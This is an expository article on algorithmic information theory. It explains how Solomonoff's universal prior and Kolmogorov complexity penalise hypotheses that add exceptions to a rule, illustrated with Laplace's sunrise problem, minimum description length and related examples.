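# How priors based on program length penalize hypotheses with exceptions

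## Program length as prior probability

A universal prior assigns weights to hypotheses before any data come in. It represents each hypothesis as a computer program and halves the hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in the program. For example, "the sun rises every day" and "the sun rises every day except day 1,826,214" both fit every sunrise on record. The number comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who took the world to be 5,000 years old and so counted 1,826,213 sunrises up to his own time. Day 1,826,214 is therefore tomorrow in this example. The first hypothesis is the base rule. The second is a special-cased hypothesis, which adds a clause to the base rule that changes what happens at one named event. The clause makes the program longer, so the second hypothesis starts with less weight.

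Ray Solomonoff, an American machine learning researcher, proposed a prior of this kind in 1964. According to Hutter (2007) in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Solomonoff combined two old principles. Occam's razor is to choose the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, while Epicurus' principle of multiple explanations is to keep every hypothesis that fits. A prior can follow both by giving every hypothesis some weight and simpler ones more. This requires a measure of simplicity, which the theory of computation provides.

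### Bits, programs and Kraft's inequality

A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1. With k bits we can distinguish 2^k things, so ten bits can pick out one item from 1,024. A program is a string of bits that a universal Turing machine reads from a tape. Such a machine is an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer, given a suitable program. The reference machine is the particular universal Turing machine on which we measure program lengths.

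The tape holds only 0s and 1s, with no separate symbol to mark the end of a program, so the program's own bits must show where it ends. Programs that do this are self-delimiting, which means that no valid program is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition, but 0 and 01 do not, because an initial 0 could be either a complete program or the start of 01.

Marking the end of a string takes extra bits. Suppose we want to write the number 13, which is 1101 in binary, in self-delimiting form. One way is to put its length, four digits, first. We write 4 in binary (100), double each digit (110000), and add the unequal pair 01 to show that the length is complete. Then we write 1101 itself. The result, 110000011101, is twelve bits long instead of four. The overhead matters less for longer strings because it grows only with the logarithm of the length.

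What we get in exchange is a set of weights that can serve as probabilities. Let a fair coin write the program, heads for 1 and tails for 0. The chance that the tosses begin with one particular program of k bits is 2^−k. Two different self-delimiting programs can never both stand at the beginning of the same run of tosses, so these chances exclude one another and add up to at most 1:

Σ 2^−length(p) ≤ 1, summed over all valid programs p.

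By Kraft's inequality, if no program is a prefix of another, the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs is at most 1, with length measured in bits. For the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. If every string of bits counted as a program, the sum would have no limit, because the two strings of length one would contribute 1, the four strings of length two another 1, and so on.

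### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs x on the reference machine. A string of one million ones has low complexity because a short program can print "1" a million times. The shortest program for a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to contain more or less the whole record.

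Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, shows that K(x) is at most n + 2 log n + c for a string x of n bits, where logarithms are to base 2 and c is a constant. The n bits copy the string, and the 2 log n bits mark its end. Most strings need nearly this many bits, because there are 2^n strings of length n but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits. Fewer than one string in 2^k can therefore have a description more than k bits shorter than the string itself. With k = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand.

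No program can compute K. One can run more and more programs and record the length of the shortest one found so far that prints x. This length falls towards K(x), but Gács points out that there is no way to know how long to wait for a given accuracy. Any number of bits quoted for a real hypothesis is therefore an upper bound, the length of the shortest program anyone has found.

The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine can read y from an extra tape. In an example from Hutter, the data consist of the same image repeated forever, and the image takes about a million bits to describe. The complexity of the whole sequence is then also about a million bits. Given one copy of the image, however, describing the rest takes only a few bits, enough for an instruction to keep printing it.

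### The prior and the mixture

A hypothesis, in this setting, is a program that generates the data or assigns probabilities to them. The universal prior gives a hypothesis H the weight

w(H) = 2^−K(H),

and by Kraft's inequality these weights add up to at most 1. One bit more means half the weight, ten bits more means about a thousandth.

Hutter prefers 2^−K(H) to other decreasing functions of length because no simple alternative can assign any hypothesis a much higher probability. If a short program can compute another prior w′, or at least approximate it from below, then K(H) is at most −log w′(H) plus the length of that program, plus a constant. So w′(H) can exceed 2^−K(H) by at most a factor that is the same for all hypotheses.

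This weighting also limits the total error in prediction. Suppose a program of K bits generates the true sequence, and someone predicts each next symbol with a mixture of all hypotheses weighted in this way. The error at each step is one minus the probability assigned to the correct symbol. Added up over the entire future, these errors come to at most K times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 69 for a 100-bit program. A low prior on a complicated truth therefore does only limited harm to prediction.

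The formula also gives positive weight to exact rules without exceptions, which some older methods did not. A natural approach to the sunrise problem treats the chance of a sunrise as an unknown number between 0 and 1 and spreads the prior evenly over that interval. This gives zero probability to any single value, including 1, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. As Hutter stresses, no number of observed sunrises would then give any probability to the claim that the sun always rises. Under the universal prior, both the base rule and the special-cased hypothesis start above zero, so the ratio between them is well defined.

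A toy language with four programs shows how the weights determine predictions. Here, 1 stands for a day with a sunrise and 0 for a day without one.

| Program | Record it prints | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1111111… (every day) | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0000000… (never) | 1/4 |
| 110 | 1010101… (every other day) | 1/8 |
| 111 | 1101111… (every day except day 3) | 1/8 |

The probability that the data begin with x is M(x), the sum of the weights of the programs whose output begins with x. Here M(11) is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, and M(110) is 1/8. After two sunrises, the probability that the sun fails on day 3 is M(110)/M(11) = 1/5.

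For a real universal machine, the sum runs over infinitely many programs, counting only the part of each program that the machine needs to print x. Hutter derives M(x) by padding every program with arbitrary bits to some large length l, treating all 2^l strings of that length as equally likely, and finding what fraction of them print something that begins with x. Short programs get a larger share because they have many more paddings than long ones. In the toy language with l = 3, the program 0 accounts for four of the eight strings and the program 111 for only one. M(x) is the limit of this fraction as l grows, which equals the probability that the machine's output begins with x when its program tape is filled by fair coin tosses.

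One can also build a mixture directly by giving each hypothesis H that assigns probabilities a weight of 2^−K(H). *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) treats this mixture and M as interchangeable for sequence prediction, since the two agree up to a multiplicative constant. Random hypotheses add nothing essentially new because each is a blend of deterministic ones. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* states that, up to a constant factor, M(x) is at least 2^−K(ρ) times ρ(x) for every hypothesis ρ whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, so each of these hypotheses keeps some weight in M.

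M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x), because some programs print x and then run forever without printing another symbol. Their weight goes to neither continuation.

### Changing the machine

All these lengths depend on the reference machine. The invariance theorem limits the dependence. Gács states it like this: there is a self-delimiting machine T such that, for any other self-delimiting machine F, some constant c satisfies

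K on T ≤ K on F + c

for all strings x and all side information y. The proof is short. Write an interpreter for F that runs on T, and put it in front of any program for F. The combined program does on T what the original did on F, and the constant is the length of the interpreter. When both machines are universal the argument works in both directions, so switching between them moves every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits.

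The fixed constant can be large. Hutter considers a constant of 100 bits reasonable, which amounts to a factor of about 10^30 in the weight of a hypothesis. Writing the number 1,826,214 in binary takes only 21 digits, so a change of machine could in principle outweigh the whole difference between our two hypotheses about the sun. Nearly every result in this field holds only up to such a constant, and the equations below are likewise correct only to within a fixed number of bits. How much freedom this leaves is disputed. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, contrasts the approach with what he calls the Bayesian establishment view, that there is no universal prior.

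### Bayes' rule as addition

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities that they gave to the data. Take logarithms to base 2 and the multiplication becomes an addition of bits:

log posterior odds of H1 over H2 = [K(H2) − K(H1)] + log [P(data|H1) / P(data|H2)].

The first term on the right is the difference in program length. The second is the log likelihood ratio, which measures how much better H1 predicted the data than H2 did. If H1 is 20 bits longer than H2 but gave the data a probability 2^30 times as high, the posterior odds favor H1 by 10 bits, or 1,024 to 1.

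Both hypotheses assign probability 1 to each of the first 1,826,213 sunrises, so the ratio in the second term is 1 and its logarithm is 0. After five thousand years of data, the odds between the two hypotheses are therefore still the prior odds.

Gács discusses an example, due to Leonid Levin, in which data overcome a difference in program length. A ruling party wins 30 elections in a row, each with more than 99 per cent of the vote. The first decimal digit of each result looks arbitrary, except that in every second election it matches the corresponding digit of π. If the elections are fair, any given sequence of 30 such digits has a probability of about 10^−30. If someone copies every second digit from π and leaves the rest to chance, the observed sequence has a probability of 10^−15. The log likelihood ratio is therefore 15 log 10, or about 50 bits in favour of fraud. But the fraud hypothesis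 needs a longer program, which must compute π and specify where its digits go. If this takes 40 extra bits, fraud is favoured by 10 bits after 30 elections. If it takes 200, about 120 elections are needed to offset the extra length.

Writing the data into a hypothesis usually lengthens its program by more than it improves the fit. Suppose a fair coin is tossed 1,000 times, and a program contains the whole record and prints it. The program assigns the data probability 1, while the fair-coin hypothesis assigns 2^−1000, so the program gains 1,000 bits on the likelihood. But for a typical record, the program needs those 1,000 bits plus a few more to mark the end, so it scores worse overall. Hutter makes the same point about theories fitted to old evidence, which the prior penalises automatically, whether or not anyone knows they were fitted. Fair tosses can still produce a misleading pattern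 by chance, but by a bound in Gács's notes, the probability that they produce a record with a description more than k bits shorter than its log-improbability is below 2^−k, which for k = 20 is less than one in a million.

### Hypotheses and events

So far, only programs have had weights. People also use "hypothesis" for looser claims, such as "the sun will fail to rise at least once". Such a claim describes an event, which is a set of possible data sequences rather than a single sequence. The probability of an event is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output falls in it (a program that only assigns probabilities contributes its weight times the probability it gives to the event). In the toy language, three programs print a record with at least one missing sunrise, so the event has probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2.

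The length rule for programs does not carry over to sentences, so a statement that takes m bits to write can't simply be given a prior of 2^−m. For example, "A and B and C and D" and "A or B or C or D" are equally long if "and" and "or" are each written as one symbol. But the first can never be more probable than the second, whatever the four letters stand for, because whenever all four claims are true, at least one of them is. If the claims are that four tosses of a fair coin each land heads, the probabilities are 1/16 and 15/16.

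The statement "toss number 1,826,214 of this fair coin lands heads" contains the same long number as our special-cased hypothesis about the sun, but its probability is 1/2. Here the number only identifies the toss, whereas the program for the sun hypothesis needs the number to produce the data.

An event can have a very long description and still be almost certain, and complements are the extreme case. If a 1,000-bit program has no shorter equivalent, then describing the event "the data come from some program other than this one" takes about 1,000 bits, because the description must specify the excluded program. The event nevertheless has all of the prior weight except 2^−1000.

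"Not this program" describes a set of programs rather than a single program, just as "not 452" describes a set of integers. The set has many members, some of them very simple, and its probability comes from them. Such sets need probabilities because we are asking about them when we ask whether something will happen.

A better objection is that the same words can express either a rule or a claim. Suppose we want to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000, using four yes-or-no facts: married, religious, college-educated, in the military. The "and" rule predicts a high income for people with all four properties, and the "or" rule predicts one for people with at least one property. More people have at least one property than have all four, but that is no reason to expect the "or" rule to predict more accurately. The two rules are about equally long, and giving them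 equal priors seems sensible. The trouble with "and" and "or" arises only when we read the formulas as claims rather than rules.

Under any prior, weights must on average fall as programs get longer. There are infinitely many programs, but only finitely many up to any given length. Only a limited number of mutually exclusive hypotheses can have a weight above any given level (no more than a thousand can have a weight above 1/1000), so beyond some length, no program has a weight above that level. A prior may still favour a particular long program over a particular short one.

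### What length still settles

The length of a statement gives a lower bound on its probability if the statement describes the data completely and in enough detail for the machine to carry it out. Such a statement is a program, or nearly one, so a statement of m bits adds about 2^−m to the sum. The probability that the data are as described is therefore at least about 2^−m, and other programs may add to it.

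The bound also applies to some incomplete descriptions. Suppose a program tests whether a finite record satisfies the statement, and the record's length is written into the test. We can add a short routine that searches all records of that length in order and prints the first one that passes. The combined program is only a constant number of bits longer than the test, and its output lies in the event.

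The search fails when no program can carry out the test. Let N be a huge number with a short definition, and consider the statement "the data are the first string, in alphabetical order, whose Kolmogorov complexity is N". The statement is short, but its probability is around 2^−N, which is negligible. No search can find the string, because a short program that found it would be a short program for a string that by definition has none. By contrast, a short program can print the first string whose length is N, provided that it can compute N. The probability then depends on how briefly N can be defined and hardly at all on how large N is.

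What about the upper side? A hypothesis has infinitely many programs: verbose ones, roundabout ones, ones with useless instructions in the middle. Perhaps their weights add up to far more than the weight of the shortest. For finite strings the coding theorem rules this out. Let m(x) be the sum of 2^−length(p) over all programs p that print exactly x and then halt. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states the theorem, there are two constants, which depend only on the machine, such that for every finite string x

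c1 · 2^−K(x) ≤ m(x) ≤ c2 · 2^−K(x).

The lower bound is immediate, since the shortest program is one term of the sum. The upper bound follows from the converse of Kraft's inequality. A program can approximate all the values m(x) from below, and they add up to at most 1, so the converse gives a self-delimiting code in which x has a codeword of about −log m(x) bits, with a single fixed decoder for all x. The decoder plus the codeword is a program for x, so K(x) cannot exceed −log m(x) by more than a constant. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* credits Levin with the result and mentions independent work by Gregory Chaitin. *Limit complexities revisited [once more]* (2012) notes that the same relation holds when the machine is given side information y that doesn't count toward program length.

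This applies to the record of the first two million days, with a single 0 at day 1,826,214. Some programs that output it store the day in binary, some store it in decimal, and some calculate it from Laplace's 5,000 years. Their combined prior weight is at most a constant times the weight of the shortest program, so finding more ways to state the same exception reduces the penalty by at most a fixed factor.

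The theorem applies to finite strings that a program prints before it halts, and it does not carry over to M. The complexity that corresponds to M(x) is the monotone complexity Km(x), the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. Gács proved in 1983 that the difference between −log M(x) and Km(x) has no finite bound, which refuted Levin's conjecture that the two agree within a constant. *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity* builds on this result. The gap is less surprising given that "the data begin with x" is an event containing every sequence that starts with x, so M(x) adds up the weights of programs whose outputs agree through x and then differ.

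The gap between Km(x) and −log M(x) is still modest. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* gives a weaker bound, under which Km(x) exceeds −log M(x) by at most the complexity of −log M(x) rounded to an integer, plus a constant. If M(x) is 2^−1000, the excess is at most the constant plus the number of bits needed to describe 1,000, which is fewer than 20.

*The Outlier Theorem Revisited* (2022) gives a related result for events in general. For a finite set of strings, none of which is the beginning of another, let i be −log of the set's total probability under M, rounded up. Then some program of roughly i bits prints a string that begins with a member of the set. The bound has a logarithmic error term and a second error term equal to the amount of information the set contains about the halting problem (the question of which programs eventually stop, which no program can answer in general).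 So unless a finite event is rich in such information, it can be probable only if it has a member that is simple to produce. For "at least one of these four tosses lands heads", four heads is such a member. The simplest way for an event to come about is therefore a fairly good guide to its probability, even though the event's description can be a very poor one.

The penalty on exceptions applies to individual programs. If a program adds a clause for day 1,826,214 to the base rule, each bit of the clause halves the program's weight relative to that rule. The probability that the sun fails to rise on that day is a sum over programs. It includes the weight of the program with the clause and the weights of programs in which the sunrises stop for good on that day. It also includes programs in which every day carries a small chance of failure, with each program's weight multiplied by that chance.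 The probability that the sun fails to rise on at least one day is a larger sum. In the toy language, before any data, the exception on day 3 has a weight of 1/8, and the probability of at least one missing sunrise is 1/2.

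## What it costs to add an exception to a rule

To build a special-cased hypothesis, we can wrap the base rule H in a conditional. For the sun it looks like this:

```
for t = 1, 2, 3, ...
    if t = 1826214:      (test for the event)
        print 0          (replacement value)
    else:
        print H(t)       (base rule, here always 1)
```

The exception E consists of the test and the replacement value, and the exception cost is the number of bits that E adds to the shortest program. Most of these bits usually go into the test, which has to locate the event. The replacement value adds almost no bits here, because the record contains only 0s and 1s, so there is only one alternative to the value the rule gives. If each entry were one of 256 symbols, there would be 255 alternatives, and specifying one would take about 8 more bits. If H assigns probabilities instead of printing symbols, E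 replaces H's probabilities for the day of the event with different ones.

### An upper bound

Let H be the shortest program for the base rule, so that its length is K(H). Let e be the shortest program that outputs E when the machine can read H from its extra tape. The length of e is K(E|H). We can then write a program for the special-cased hypothesis in three parts: a wrapper, then H, then e. The wrapper is a fixed set of instructions, the same for every rule and every exception. It makes the machine read H and e, run e with H at hand to get the test and the replacement value, and continue as in the pseudocode. The program needs no separators, because H and e both show where they end. Adding up the lengths gives

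K(H with E) ≤ K(H) + K(E|H) + c,

where c is the length of the wrapper. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the corresponding inequality for any pair of strings, as the easy half of a theorem called the chain rule.

The prior odds of H against H with E are therefore at most 2^(K(E|H) + c), or about 2^K(E|H). However strange the exception, the length of its description limits how much the prior can penalize it. The self-delimiting scheme that encoded the number 13 in 12 bits encodes 1,826,214 in 33, using 21 for the number itself and 12 for its length. The odds against an exception on that day are therefore at most about 8.6 billion to one, apart from the constant factor.

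The ceiling can be much lower if H already contains something that helps locate the event. Suppose that H includes a table of solar eclipses, and E has the sun fail to rise on the day after the fortieth eclipse in the table. Specifying that day from scratch might take 33 bits. With H available, e needs only the number 40, which takes 14 bits in the same scheme, and an instruction to look it up. The length of H makes no difference by itself. A clause that adds 33 bits to a ten-bit rule also adds 33 bits to a million-bit theory, unless the theory helps describe the event.

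### When the bound is nearly exact

The upper bound leaves open whether some shorter program produces the same record without containing H and E as separate parts. We can rule this out if H and E are both recoverable from the combined program. Suppose that a procedure of r bits takes the shortest program for H with E and returns both H and E. The program and the procedure together describe the pair, so

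K(H, E) ≤ K(H with E) + r + a constant.

The full chain rule, which Bédard also proves, states that K(H, E) equals K(H) + K(E|H) to within a constant. Putting the two together gives

K(H with E) ≥ K(H) + K(E|H) − r − c′

for another constant c′. When r is small, the exception cost is therefore K(E|H), give or take a fixed number of bits.

The error in the chain rule stays within a constant because H is the shortest program for the rule. *The Informational Cost of Structure* (2026) points out that conditioning on another statement of the rule can make the error grow logarithmically. The shortest program's length gives K(H), which no general procedure can compute from the rule alone. The chain rule resembles an older equation for entropy in Shannon's information theory, but entropies are averages over a probability distribution. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls it remarkable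 that the algorithmic version holds for individual objects. The penalty for an exception therefore depends on the particular rule and exception, with no averaging over other exceptions that might have occurred.

The sun hypothesis meets the condition because a short procedure can run the combined program until it prints a 0, record the day, and return that day with the one-line program that prints 1 forever.

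The condition fails if H is full of arbitrary detail. Suppose H is a table of 1,000 coin tosses and E reverses toss 437. The result is another table of 1,000 tosses, typically as irregular as the first, and nothing in it marks toss 437 as altered. A procedure that restores H has to contain the number 437, which takes about ten bits, and these cancel the ten bits that E seemed to add. Nearly all tables of this length have about the same complexity, so the exception adds almost nothing to the complexity of H.

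The exception cost can be negative. Let H be "the sun rises every day except day 1,826,214", and let E be "on the first day when H prints 0, print 1". Adding E to H gives "the sun rises every day", whose shortest program doesn't need to name a day. If naming the day took 30 bits, the exception cost is about −30 bits, and the combined hypothesis has about a billion times the prior probability of H. Correcting a misprint in a table of logarithms also has a negative exception cost. The correction is an exception to the printed table, but a short formula generates the corrected table, while generating the printed one takes the formula plus the misprint.

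Adding an exception can reduce the length of the shortest program by only a limited amount. We can recover H by undoing the change to the combined hypothesis, so the upper bound also applies in reverse. The reduction is at most the number of bits needed to put the irregularity back, plus a constant. It doesn't matter which hypothesis we call the rule and which the exception, since the prior odds depend only on the lengths of the two shortest programs.

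### All the exceptions together

The base rule about the sun has a variant for every day on which the sun might fail to rise, so there are infinitely many variants, each with a weight above zero. Their total is nevertheless limited. For a fixed H, no shortest program for one exception is the beginning of a shortest program for another, so by Kraft's inequality

Σ 2^−K(E|H) ≤ 1, summed over all exceptions E.

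If one procedure of r bits recovers H and E from every variant, the lower bound on K(H with E) turns this into a limit on the prior weights:

Σ w(H with E) ≤ 2^(r + c′) · w(H).

All the single-exception variants together weigh at most a constant times as much as the base rule. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the constant is small, but we can often prove a tighter bound for a given programming language. If every exception clause starts with the same ten-bit instruction, followed by a self-delimiting code for the day, the programs of this form together weigh at most 1/1,024 as much as the base rule.

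The table of coin tosses shows why the condition on r is needed. There are 1,000 ways to reverse a single toss, and each resulting table has roughly the same weight as the original, so together they have about 1,000 times its weight.

Bédard reaches the same kind of bound by another route. The sum of 2^−K(x, y) over all pairs of strings is at most 1, and for each y, a program can approximate the sum over x from below. Any function of y that can be approximated this way and has a total of at most 1 is bounded by a constant times 2^−K(y), so the sum over x is too. He uses this bound to prove the harder half of the chain rule.

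Because the weights must have a finite sum, the number of bits needed to name day t must also grow somewhat faster than log t. If every day took only log t bits, the weights would be proportional to 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) shows that n zeros followed by a one have complexity at most log n plus a constant, and that most such strings come close to this bound, but it uses a variant of complexity that leaves out the bits for marking the end of a program. For self-delimiting programs, Bédard's upper bound is log t + log log t + log log log t plus a much smaller remainder, and infinitely many numbers need more bits than the sum of the first three terms.

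*Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Li and Vitanyi, 1992) describes a practical code of this form, due to the information theorist Jorma Rissanen. The codeword for n has length log n + log log n + …, keeping only the positive terms, plus log 2.865. That constant makes the weights sum to exactly 1. The code encodes day 1,826,214 in about 30 bits, three fewer than the scheme that puts the length first.

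### Counting exceptions in a million observations

Now suppose the record covers one million days and the program already contains this number. Every day then has a label of the same length, which needs no end marker, so specifying one arbitrary exception takes log 10^6, or about 20 bits. Bédard sets an exercise on the general version, which states that any member of a finite set A with |A| members has complexity at most K(A) + log |A| plus a constant. This is because a program can describe the set and then give the member's position in it.

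Specifying three exceptions takes about 57 bits, the logarithm of C(10^6, 3), which is the number of ways to choose three days from a million. Listing the days one by one would take about 60 bits, three times as many as for one exception, because a list also records their order. The order doesn't matter to the hypothesis, so six different lists describe the same three exceptions. Leaving out the order saves only about 3 bits for three exceptions, but it saves about 525 bits for a hundred, because a hundred days can be listed in 100! different orders and log 100! is about 525 bits.

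| Number of exceptions | Bits as an ordered list | Bits as a set | Bits per exception in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 19.9 |
| 3 | 60 | 57 | 19.1 |
| 20 | 399 | 338 | 16.9 |
| 100 | 1,993 | 1,468 | 14.7 |

These figures apply to arbitrary exceptions and leave out the few bits needed to state how many there are. Some sets of a hundred days have much shorter descriptions, but by the usual counting argument, fewer than one set in a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than the figure in the table.

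### Listing exceptions or calling them noise

A hypothesis can also account for a hundred missing sunrises without listing them, by giving the sun an independent 1/10,000 probability of failing to rise each day. Under this statistical rule, each missing sunrise has a surprisal of 13.29 bits, so a hundred of them come to 1,329 bits. Each of the 999,900 ordinary days has a surprisal of only 0.000144 bits, but together they add another 144, for a total of 1,473 bits.

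The program with the full set of exceptions prints the record exactly, so its surprisal is zero. Naming the hundred exceptional days adds 1,468 bits to its length, which leaves its total about five bits lower than the alternative's.

The statistical rule gives the same probability to every record with exactly a hundred exceptions. The surprisal of one such record is therefore the cost of picking it out from the others, plus the surprisal of there being a hundred exceptions in the first place:

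surprisal of the record = log C(n, k) − log P(k exceptions in n days).

The first term is the 1,468 bits. The probability of exactly a hundred exceptions at this rate is about 4 per cent, which accounts for the other five bits. So a list can gain at most the surprisal of the count over noise. This surprisal grows very slowly, reaching only about eight bits for 10,000 exceptions in a hundred million days.

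Even those few bits mostly reflect how the lengths are counted. A program with a list also has to encode the list's length, a hundred entries, which takes 15 bits in the length-first scheme. The statistical rule has to encode its rate, which takes a similar number of bits. The two hypotheses end up within a few bits of each other, and which one is shorter depends on details of the language.

Li and Vitanyi trace this way of counting to Andrei Kolmogorov. It records a sequence of n outcomes by stating how often each outcome occurred, then giving the sequence's index among all sequences with the same counts. For long sequences, the record's length is about n times the entropy of the frequencies. With frequencies of 1/10,000 and 9,999/10,000, the entropy is 0.001473 bits per day, so a million days again take 1,473 bits.

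The list's loss in prior weight offsets its gain in fit, as with the program that stored 1,000 coin tosses. The list also doesn't predict failures after day one million. If failures continue at the old rate, a program with a list needs roughly another 1,468 bits of clauses for the second million days, while the statistical rule needs no change.

This near tie depends on the exceptions being irregular. If the hundred missing sunrises fell on every ten-thousandth day, a test for whether t is divisible by 10,000, which might take 30 bits, would replace the list. The surprisal under the statistical rule would still be 1,473 bits, because the rule gives the same probability to a regular arrangement as to any other. The exact rule would then need over 1,400 fewer bits in total than the statistical rule.

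### One event or a class of events

A single test can cover a whole class of events, and the penalty for adding it depends on the length of the class's description, regardless of how many events the class contains. For example, a clause might change the output on every day whose number is a power of two. The first million days contain twenty such days, from day 1 to day 524,288. Specifying them as an arbitrary set of twenty days would take 338 bits. A program can instead check whether the day number t, written in binary, contains exactly one 1. That check takes one line of code, which also covers the infinitely many later powers of two.

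An exception for every member of a class can take fewer bits than an exception for a single member. Let m be an arbitrary twenty-digit binary number. A clause for "day 2^m" has to specify m, which takes at least about 20 bits for a typical m, while a clause for "every day that is a power of two" needs no such number. Similarly, "every power of two except 2^17" takes more bits than "every power of two", although it makes fewer exceptions to the base rule.

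The number of possible exceptions does matter when the actual ones are arbitrary. Suppose a coin toss decides, for each power of two, whether the sun rises on that day. Describing the exceptions then takes one bit per power of two, in addition to the line of code. That is 20 bits for the first million days, and one more each time the record doubles in length.

The length an exception adds to a program does not depend on how much of the record it changes. Suppose a base rule calculates a planet's position each day from its position the day before. An exception that shifts the planet once will alter every later entry, which can mean infinitely many changes, but the added clause only has to describe one shift on one day.

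### Rules with exceptions in practice

No program can compute K, so practical methods choose one code for rules and another for exceptions, then look for the smallest total length. Rissanen called this the minimum description length principle. It selects the theory that minimizes the length of the theory plus the length of the data encoded using that theory. Li and Vitanyi derive it from the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule, with K(H) as the length of the theory and −log P(data|H) as the length of the encoded data.

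Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, apply this to rules with named exceptions. Their example is a table of 14 Saturday mornings, with the outlook, temperature, humidity and wind for each, and a last column showing whether the morning suits some unspecified activity. Two people have the table, but one of them lacks the last column. The other has to send it in as few bits as possible. Sending the column as it stands takes 14 bits. The alternative is to sort the mornings into categories by their weather, give each category a default answer, and name the exceptions. If a category contains n mornings with k exceptions, and both people know that k is at most b, the exceptions cost

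log(b + 1) + log C(n, k) bits.

The first term states the number of exceptions and the second identifies them.

Quinlan and Rivest try the code on the whole column, without sorting the mornings first. Nine of the 14 mornings are suitable, so with "unsuitable" as the default, the column takes log 15 + log 2002 = 14.874 bits. This is slightly more than the 14 bits needed to send the column plain, because nine out of 14 are too many to treat as exceptions. With one exception in 14, the same formula gives 7.7 bits.

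A decision tree can remove the exceptions. In this table, overcast mornings are always suitable, sunny ones are suitable if the humidity is normal, and rainy ones if there is no wind. But the sender then has to transmit the tree, and whether this shortens the whole message depends on the codes used for trees and exceptions. Quinlan and Rivest warn that an inefficient code for exceptions leads to trees that are too large, while an inefficient code for trees leads to trees that are too small. In the million-day record, a method that encoded the hundred exceptions as an ordered list would use 525 more bits than necessary, and could add up to 525 bits of spurious rules to eliminate them. Quinlan and Rivest also note that a tree with no exceptions on the known cases often does worse on new ones, because it has fitted accidents of the data.

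Li and Vitanyi report a handwriting experiment in which the shortest total description still included some exceptions. One person drew each of 62 letters and digits three times, for 186 drawings. The program stored prototypes of the characters, and a setting called the feature extraction interval controlled how detailed they were. The code for each misclassified drawing added to the total length. Very detailed prototypes produced no errors but took up a lot of space. The total was smallest at an interval of eight, where the program classified 98.2 per cent of the drawings correctly. When the same person drew all 62 characters again, the program made no mistakes at intervals of five, six and seven, so the interval with the smallest total was close to the best setting but did not match it. This was a small test with one writer.

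A toy example in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* shows that including too much of the data in a rule can increase the total encoding length. Encoding the string "themanonthemoon" takes 42 bits with a grammar that contains only single letters. Adding the word "the" to the grammar reduces this to 40 bits, including the bits needed for the extra word. A third grammar has long, highly specific entries, so the string itself takes very few bits to encode, but the total rises to 48 bits.

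An exception that covers a class of cases takes extra bits to state, but it can gradually save as many bits in encoding the data. *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2010) discusses how children learn that "I'm gonna leave" is English and "I'm gonna the store" is not, although hardly anyone corrects them. The general rule lets "going to" contract everywhere. A grammar with an exception blocks the contraction before a place, and needs extra bits to define the two situations. But it needs no bits to record whether the speaker contracted the phrase before a place, since that never happens. The learner should adopt the exception once the total bits saved match the extra bits needed to state it. If the exception added 100 bits to the grammar and saved half a bit per relevant sentence, this would take 200 such sentences.

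The method predicted learning times for 17 such restrictions, using frequencies from a 385-million-word collection of American English. Some restrictions appeared learnable within a few years, but others would take longer than a human life. The predicted times also depend on how many symbols the child's grammar already contains. They fall by about half with 200 symbols instead of 100,000, which is consistent with naming one symbol taking 7.6 bits in the smaller grammar and 16.6 in the larger. Hsu and colleagues therefore treat the results as a ranking of which exceptions are easier to learn, not as estimates of how many years each takes.

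## Expecting an exception at a particular time

The probability that the sun fails to rise tomorrow is a sum over many programs, and the program with a clause for tomorrow's date is only one of them. Hutter proved that adding all the others changes the answer by at most a constant factor. Let 1^n stand for a record of n sunrises in a row (a string of n ones, not a power), and let M(0|1^n) = M(1^n 0)/M(1^n) be the probability that the next day brings a failure. Then

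M(0|1^n) = 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor.

The probability therefore depends on how many bits it takes to specify the day, as does the length that a single exception clause adds to a program. Here n can be either the number of sunrises so far or the number of the day of the failure, because K(n) and K(n + 1) differ by at most a constant.

### Why the probability is 2^−K(n)

The lower bound comes from one program, which prints n ones and then a zero. It consists of c bits of fixed instructions and the shortest program for n, so M(1^n 0) is at least 2^−(K(n) + c). Dividing M(1^n 0) by M(1^n) gives the probability of a zero after n ones, and because M(1^n) is at most 1, that probability has the same lower bound.

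For the upper bound, we look at the records for every possible day of the first failure, which are 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. None of these strings is the beginning of another, so the events they describe exclude one another and their probabilities M(1^n 0) add up to at most 1. A program can also approximate all of these probabilities from below by running every possible program in parallel and adding up the weights of those that print 1^n 0. We have already seen that any values with these two properties are at most a constant times 2^−K(n), so this bound holds for M(1^n 0).

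We still have to divide by M(1^n). M(1^n) is at least the weight of the program that prints 1 forever, which is only a few instructions long, so the division adds at most another constant factor.

Hutter's general result covers any sequence, but its upper bound is looser. The probability of a wrong symbol at step n lies between 2^−K(n) and 2^(2Km − K(n)), up to constants, where Km is the length of the shortest program for the sequence so far. The upper bound includes Km twice, because the approximating program must encode the sequence to detect a departure from it, and because the calculation divides by the probability of the sequence so far. If the sequence needs a 100-bit program, the upper bound is uninformative until K(n) exceeds 200.

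### Three predictions about the next sunrise

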